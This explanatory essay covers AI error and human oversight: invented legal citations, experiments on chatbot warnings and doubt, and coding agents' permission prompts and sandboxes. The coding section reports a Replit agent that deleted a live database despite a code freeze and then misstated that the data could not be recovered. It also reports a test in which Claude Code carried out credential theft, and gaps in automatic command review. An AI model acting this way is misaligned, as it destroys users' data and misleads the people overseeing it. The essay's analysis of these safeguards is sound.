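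Courts often punish lawyers more for how they respond to a mistake than for the mistake itself. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they tried to correct the errors. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors, but only after they have failed to catch them.

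### Why the check doesn't happen

An invented citation looks just like a real one. It has the names of two parties, a volume and page number, a court and a year, so a lawyer who reads the brief carefully but doesn't look up the case will find nothing wrong.

Some lawyers may not think of themselves as using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Someone using a search engine might not think of a policy about chatbots.

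The software is also usually right. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a lawyer in a New York case, *LeTennier*, defended himself by telling the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The judges weren't impressed. If each citation has a 90% chance of being correct, a brief with 20 of them has an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

A more accurate tool makes checking more tedious. At 99% accuracy, the same 20-citation brief still has an 18% chance of containing an error, but a lawyer has to look up 100 citations, on average, to find one. Drivers face the same tedium when they supervise automation that goes weeks without a mistake. Checking a sample doesn't help much. If one of the 20 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it.

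Deadlines leave less time to check citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a lawyer in Delaware said he received a brief at the last minute. It contained AI-invented authorities from other lawyers on his side. He took responsibility anyway, and the judge fined only the two other lawyers.

Involving more people doesn't guarantee more checking, because each person can reasonably assume that someone else has opened the cases. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight misused or misquoted authorities in a motion that two lawyers had signed. Rollo had assigned two people to check his citations, which probably made him more comfortable not checking them himself.

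A lawyer can also think the software has already checked the citations. State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that fake authorities appeared across eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI tool thought it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research service, and checked citations internally, which it didn't. More training might have corrected her, but so might a label beside each citation showing whether the software had looked it up.

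Court records can't show which of these causes matters most. That requires controlled experiments, which researchers have run with physicians and other users.

### Putting the check in the software

One common design is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of real documents, then gives the relevant ones to the model and asks it to answer from them. If the answer links to its sources, a lawyer can open each case with a click instead of searching for it.

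This reduces invention but doesn't eliminate error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. The study came out in 2025, but its tests date from 2024, so the figures are out of date. Current tools are probably better, though no comparable measurement of them appears to exist.

AI tools sold to lawyers still aren't safe to use without checking. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. In Charlotin's database, Vaquill found 117 entries involving American lawyers that named a tool. About half named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These numbers can't be used to compare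 reliability, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each kind of tool.

A separate program can check a brief before the lawyer files it. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools that compare citations with court records, and Charlotin has built a checker called PelAIkan. How much such a program can do depends on the kind of error, and Charlotin's database distinguishes several kinds.

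| Error | What a program can do | What the lawyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look for the citation in a database of real opinions | Look up any real cases missing from the database |
| False quotation | Search the opinion for the quoted words | Find out what the court did write |
| Misrepresented case | Flag passages that may not support the claim | Read the opinion |
| Repealed law | Compare it with the current law | Work out which version applies |

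The first two checks are mechanical, so a program can do them for every citation, but the third requires legal judgment. A program that looked only for nonexistent cases would have missed most of the errors in Rollo's corrected brief. As invented cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be of this kind, and judges will find them harder to spot.

Courts have mostly responded with more instructions. At least one state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and their citations are accurate, according to the UNC Law Library. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they checked every citation. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a similar rule and decided against it.

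A certificate makes the lawyer pause, and a lawyer who signs one falsely is easier to punish. But a lawyer's signature already certifies that the law supports the filing. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn observes that the problem has persisted despite courts' orders on AI, ethics opinions and training.

Courts could instead run an automatic citation check when a lawyer uploads a brief, and hold the brief until the lawyer has dealt with each citation the program can't find. This would delay only briefs with a suspicious citation. Some lawyers would start relying on the program, so courts would have to make clear that it checks only whether a case exists.

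### Legal advice without a lawyer

OpenAI's usage policy bars tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A law firm can easily follow this rule, but it doesn't help people who use ChatGPT because they can't afford a lawyer.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an insurer's allegations against OpenAI. According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her that she couldn't reopen it. She uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked if he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, so she fired him and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

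ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's claim that 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements followed in that case. After the court denied her motion, Dela Torre used ChatGPT to bring a second lawsuit. Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practicing law without a license and abusing the legal process.

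In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practice law. The case was still pending in October.

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". That is a good argument against banning legal help from chatbots, since many people would otherwise have no help at all. But if OpenAI is proud that people without lawyers use ChatGPT in court, it can't easily treat the same use as a surprising violation of its usage policy.

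Nippon replied that if ChatGPT is a tool, product liability law makes OpenAI responsible for it. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* also treats the case as one about design. But Nippon didn't sue over a defective product, and product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not legal bills. Nippon's best point is that it never agreed to OpenAI's terms and had no way to make Dela Torre follow them.

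A reasonable alternative design for ChatGPT could still answer some legal questions. It could explain that a signed release usually ends a case, and look up citations before putting them in a motion. Dela Torre might have gone ahead anyway, since her own lawyer had already told her the same thing about releases.

### Should the lawyer bear all the responsibility?

There is a strong case for leaving responsibility with trained users. The lawyer knows the client, the court and the purpose of each citation, and signs the filing. Clients pay for the lawyer's judgment on these matters. Partners were responsible for junior lawyers' mistakes long before AI, and the law schools that trained those juniors were not expected to share the fines.

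This works well as long as the lawyer is the one harmed by a mistake, but often someone else is. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony that a lawyer then used in a client's appeal. The client had far more to lose than the lawyer and was probably less able to catch the error.

False citations also waste the time of opposing lawyers, who have to look for cases that don't exist. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had also ended the case as a punishment, so the client may have lost more than the lawyer. Most opponents get far less than $39,000. Only 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar,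 and the median of those payments is $3,000.

Fines of that size may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer takes 100 minutes to check 20 citations, which costs about $580 at $350 an hour. If the tool gets 99% of citations right, an unchecked brief has an 18% chance of containing an error, so the expected fine is about $550 even if the court catches every error and fines the lawyer $3,000. Suspension and embarrassment are stronger deterrents, but a lawyer in a hurry may not expect to be caught.

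Larger fines would help, except with lawyers who think the software has already checked the citations, and they would do little about people who have no lawyer and no money. Sanctions also give the software's maker little reason to add a check unless customers demand one.

Courts can hold the lawyer fully responsible for a filing and still expect more of the company that made the software. Leaving the final check to the lawyer makes sense when the software may have misread a real case, because software can't yet be trusted to catch that kind of error. The argument is much weaker for invented cases, especially when the company sells a legal research tool and already has the database needed to look them up.

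## Experiments on warnings, disclaimers and forced checking

The lawyers who filed invented citations had a duty to check them, but their cases can't show what would have made them do so. Experiments can come closer, because researchers plant wrong answers, randomly choose who sees a warning, and count how many people in each group follow the wrong answers.

### Terms of service and browser warnings

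People rarely read long legal text. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to sign up for a social network that didn't exist. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74% skipped it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included clauses about sharing data with employers and paying with a first-born child, and 98% of the participants missed them. OpenAI's rule that users must check answers before relying on them is in a document of this kind.

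Short warnings can be effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fake websites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70% of Chrome's.

Firefox and Chrome have different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. But when Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's warning to make going back the obvious choice (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015), the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, even though most still didn't understand the threat.

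So people do heed some warnings. But a browser warning appears rarely, covers the page the user wanted and makes the safe choice the easy one, so it works partly as a guard. The notice beneath a chatbot's reply is always there and blocks nothing. The browser studies therefore support a different kind of chatbot warning and offer little support for the current one.

### The notice under the chat box

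Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time if they saw the warning and 15.3% if they didn't.

The title overstates the evidence. The students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people in earlier studies gave to advisers, so the warning had little trust to reduce. They had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have made them harder to sway. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because both diagnoses fit each case, a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

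*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review covered in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard. That is probably right, but few studies have tested it directly. A chatbot company could settle the matter quickly by hiding the notice from a random sample of users and comparing how often they and other users open sources or ask for evidence.

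### Where the medical disclaimers went

Chatbots used to add their own disclaimers to many medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

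The baseline was a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Users asking about dangerous drug combinations therefore lost few disclaimers when these later disappeared.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* by sending 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a professional, with more urgency when the symptoms sounded serious. All the patients were describing undiagnosed symptoms, for which a referral is the natural reply, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

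Newer models may still omit disclaimers when a question includes an image. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to a written question about back pain, but in none of their answers to questions that included an image.

"See a doctor" is more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it gives the user something to do. None of these three studies measured whether users follow that advice.

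### Doubt inside the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, which a fixed notice can't. The wording greatly affects how often people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so probably only about 25 people judged each phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

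*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes a fuller experiment, though the AI it used is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong, and a fourth group had no AI. In two of the AI groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either personal ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

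| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with personal doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Having the AI express personal doubt helped, but people without AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong, probably because they looked things up. An estimated 93% of the answers in the group without AI drew on an internet search, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never expressed doubt.

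### Two ways to be wrong

A measure that makes people more suspicious in general will reduce overreliance but also increase underreliance, the rejection of right answers.

When the AI expressed doubt in impersonal wording, participants' accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong, but fell from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions it got right. The gain slightly outweighed the loss because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Most products are more accurate than that, so the same wording could lower their users' overall accuracy.

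Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and users react at the same rates as in the experiment.

| Policy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never express doubt | 47 | 67 | 114 |
| Express doubt about every answer | 152 | 52 | 204 |
| Express doubt about 60 wrong and 45 right answers | 52 | 58 | 110 |

Users who doubt everything avoid 15 wrong answers but lose 105 right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of drug doses, where rejecting a right answer may mean a phone call to a pharmacist, but it is unlikely to be true of restaurant recommendations.

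The third policy does better because it mostly expresses doubt about wrong answers. It would probably do even better in practice, because users could learn to take well-placed doubts seriously. Participants in the experiment had no reason to do so, since the researchers assigned doubt at random. A company that wants less overreliance should therefore care more about which answers carry a warning than about how many do.

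### Explanations and links

Explanations might help users spot bad arguments by letting them follow the AI's reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 308 people with yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw AI answers with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table gives the share who agreed with the AI.

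| What came with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. Links made people agree more when the AI was right and less when it was wrong. But about two-thirds of people still accepted wrong answers that came with links, and adding an explanation, as chatbots nearly always do, removed most of the links' benefit.

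Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened the links, and 45 opened them every time they could. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar split in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was wrong on three of them. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer. If this holds outside the laboratory, warnings on individual answers will mostly reach people who would have checked anyway. Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other half did.

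Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web pages were not. This is weak evidence against web search, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict or mislead.

Evidence from real conversations is less encouraging about links and expressions of uncertainty. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 368,644 exchanges, most from 2025 or earlier, in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Their odds of asking for evidence rather than accepting the answer were only 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. About a third of the answers appealed to an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

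These figures are observational, so they can't show what doubt causes. The transcripts also don't show what users did in other tabs. Still, the effect of doubt looks much smaller than in the experiment, perhaps because participants there knew that the questions had correct answers and that someone would grade their work.

### Making people think first

A product can require people to think as part of the procedure instead of asking them to check. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, a form of friction. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is still one of the main experiments on it. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

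Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for it.
- They had to choose for themselves first, and could then change their answer.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people accepted its suggestion if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people with no AI found it. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

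Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, because they caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the remaining questions from roughly 72% to 67%.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs. The experiment was too small to be sure that they are about equally good, but if they are, the button is the best choice because it takes a second and the delay takes thirty. Forcing people to check can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which it made people defer to the machine more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

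Deciding first also suits some products better than others. A doctor can form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a person who asks a chatbot about South American plant life probably has no opinion to commit to, so any check has to come after the answer. In one experiment summarized in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 77 people used a chatbot with planted misinformation, and those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs. Software can detect copying, so it could ask users to check the answer only when they copy from it.

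### Doctors with twenty hours of training

Most of these participants were members of the public answering questions that didn't matter to them. Professionals might do better, especially those taught how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an experiment with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

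The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. That is a difference of 11.6 points, but the newsletter gives the reduction as 14, which may be a statistically adjusted figure. Both figures cover all six cases. If the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 23 points lower on those.

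The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the AI, the protections a hospital is most likely to offer, fell far short of fully protecting physicians from bad advice. It doesn't show that GPT-4o made them worse than they would have been alone, because the trial had no group without AI, and we should expect physicians to do worse with bad advice than with good advice, even when it comes from a colleague. Planting errors in half the cases also exaggerates how often a real system would mislead them.

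### What happens when the AI improves

All of these experiments used AI models from 2025 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes, which gives users less reason to check, as it does with drivers and lawyers.

The remaining errors are also harder to catch, because developers tend to fix the conspicuous ones. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A better model contradicts itself less often, so its users have fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

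Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that chatbots had publicly failed in their experiment, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. The questions that chatbots still got wrong had confusing sources, which are also hard for a person to check.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Users respond by checking 10% of answers instead of 50%, and when they check a wrong answer, they catch the error 40% of the time instead of 80%. In 1,000 answers, they used to catch 40 of 100 errors and miss 60. Now they miss, on average, 9.6 of 10.

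The better chatbot is still much safer, and it would be silly to keep a model unreliable so that people stay alert. But users who once caught 40% of the errors now catch 4%, so the instruction to check has nearly stopped working as a safeguard. The gain in safety also depends on people using the chatbot as they did before. If they ask it more than six times as many questions, they will accept more wrong answers in total than before, and they may also start trusting it with more dangerous questions.

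Disclaimers also seem to become less common as models improve. When Sharma and colleagues tested models on medical images, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers. Both changes may simply have happened over time, without one causing the other, but a user who sees an error in 2026 is less likely than before to see a warning beside it.

### Who pays for friction

The evidence that users hate friction is weaker than people often suggest. Participants in the meal experiment rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 on a five-point scale with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off mainly on the finding that people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. These correlations could mean that effective friction is unpleasant,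 or just that people who trust the system are more likely to accept its mistakes.

In *I’m Not Sure, But…*, people whose AI said "I'm not sure" were less willing to use it in the future, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25. The impersonal wording did not reduce willingness, but it also did less to prevent overreliance.

Companies can lose customers by irritating them even mildly, while the people who benefit never learn of the error they avoided. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argues that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use chatbots more. That is a plausible motive, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they removed the disclaimers on purpose. Companies face a similar temptation to make chatbots warm and flattering, since users enjoy such chatbots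 and agree with more of their mistakes.

Friction also doesn't always help everyone equally. When the AI was wrong on the full meal task, friction raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, both groups gained about the same amount. It's reasonable to worry that friction mainly helps people who already think carefully, but one experiment with mixed results isn't a good enough reason to give up on friction.

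The better objection is that the delay wastes the time of people who didn't need the help. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and waits 30 seconds for each answer would lose about 60 hours a year. A company can avoid most of this by delaying only answers where a mistake would be serious and the user could realistically catch it. For example, a chatbot could pause before giving a drug dose and link to the official label, but give a pasta recipe immediately.

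## Coding agents: permission prompts that users approve by habit

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can act on a programmer's computer. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands to test the result, and repeats these steps until the program works. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode work roughly this way.

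A bad command can do harm that never appears in the finished code. It might delete files, expose a password or damage a database that customers depend on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a server. Another tried to change the structure of a live database.

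Coding agents have therefore usually stopped to ask for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's original default, under which the agent could read files but needed permission to change them or run most commands. The user saw the proposed action and clicked to allow or refuse it.

The permission prompt is a written instruction to read a command and decide whether to allow it. Because the agent waits for an answer, the prompt is stronger than the notice beneath a chatbot's reply. But it stops a dangerous command only if the user reads the command, understands it and refuses.

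### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* and its article on auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, meaning that users have become used to the prompts.

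A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve prompts by habit. Most of the commands an agent proposes are routine, such as running the project's tests. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 times as many commands as that reviewer would, presumably because they often want the agent to do something else.

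To show that users approve prompts carelessly, researchers need cases where people approved something they should have refused, or where the same people became less careful while the requests stayed the same. There is now some evidence of both.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as they got used to the prompts.

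The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result when it was about to stop prompting by default. The 13.6% figure may therefore be lower than the rate in real work. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes didn't change.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real projects, where it followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical submission didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects went down. Habit seems at least as likely an explanation as reviewers learning which agent code they could safely trust. However, the reviewers were checking finished code, not answering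 permission prompts.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed their agent's code and how closely they looked at actions before approving them. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Among the rest, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

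Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This is a poor sign for any plan to fix the problem with more warnings, though it doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

### Prompts that people can't judge

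Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste, but people clearly do read the plans.

A permission prompt often shows a line of code whose effects aren't obvious, whereas a plan is written in ordinary language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have missed the danger.

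People click through permission prompts because of time pressure as well as fatigue. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described skipping reviews when they were short of time. The paper suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could undo the action. That would help a hurried user decide which prompts deserve attention.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

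Users can also let the agent run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have shifted from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

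That is a reasonable way to work with a competent assistant, and another reason not to equate automatic approval with carelessness. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns alone.

Interruptions may also have little to do with safety. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A user has time to interrupt an hour-long redesign that is going badly, but a deletion may be over before anyone notices it.

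### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces on a program. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and blocks network connections that the user hasn't approved. The agent rarely needs to ask permission to act within those limits. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

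The 84% measures how much less often the agent interrupts people, not how much harm the sandbox prevents. The safety argument for the sandbox is that its limits hold even if nobody is paying attention. In an internal security test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a request that included stealing the employee's credentials. The agent carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a check on what the user wanted would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped it.

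OpenAI also applies a sandbox automatically in Codex's default mode to reduce approval fatigue. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), GitHub Copilot has a sandbox too, while the coding agent Devin asks users to approve a whole plan. OpenAI and GitHub don't appear to have published approval rates comparable to Anthropic's.

Sandboxes take work to set up, and a task that needs the network or another folder requires an exception, which can be too broad. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in an isolated virtual machine because its users can't be expected to understand commands. Someone outside the company found that files could still be sent out through a connection the product needed, and Anthropic had to restrict that connection.

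### The Replit database

Users of coding agents also give the agent instructions, which it may not follow. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune (2025) reported.

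SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent later told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data, and he recovered it himself. It also produced an apology that blamed panic, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what went wrong.

A twelfth warning probably wouldn't have helped, because a code freeze that exists only as text in a conversation depends on the model following it every time. The agent could delete live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the published app, which Lemkin hadn't realized.

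Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Within days the company started to separate test data from live data. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Replit also added a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

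One approval step remains, when the user publishes an update. Changes to the structure of the test database then carry over to the live one, and some can erase data. Replit flags these changes, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. Users may click through this prompt too, but it appears only when they publish, and it warns them about the consequence instead of showing a command.

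Such dramatic disobedience may be uncommon. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a gate that blocked forbidden requests. The gate blocked requests in only 5 of 90 steps, all involving the same agent, though in one of those steps it blocked seven requests. Agents take so many steps that even a low rate of disobedience is a good reason to have a gate.

### Making actions reversible

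Replit also strengthened its system for undoing mistakes. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that the system automatically saves the code, files, conversation and connected databases, so a user can return to an earlier state. This doesn't prevent mistakes, but it can reduce the damage from a serious one to a few hours of lost work.

Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer or leaking a password. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, though the figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions. If it is close, a company could make nearly every action reversible and ask for approval only for the rest.

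### Letting software review the commands

Automatic review gives the approval decision to another AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as editing files in the project run without review. A quick filter checks riskier actions, and a slower check re-examines any that the filter flags. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

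When Anthropic first described the system, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up some code doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history.

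In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point. This is the strongest evidence against keeping the prompts as a second check, at least when reviewers are this inattentive.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems.

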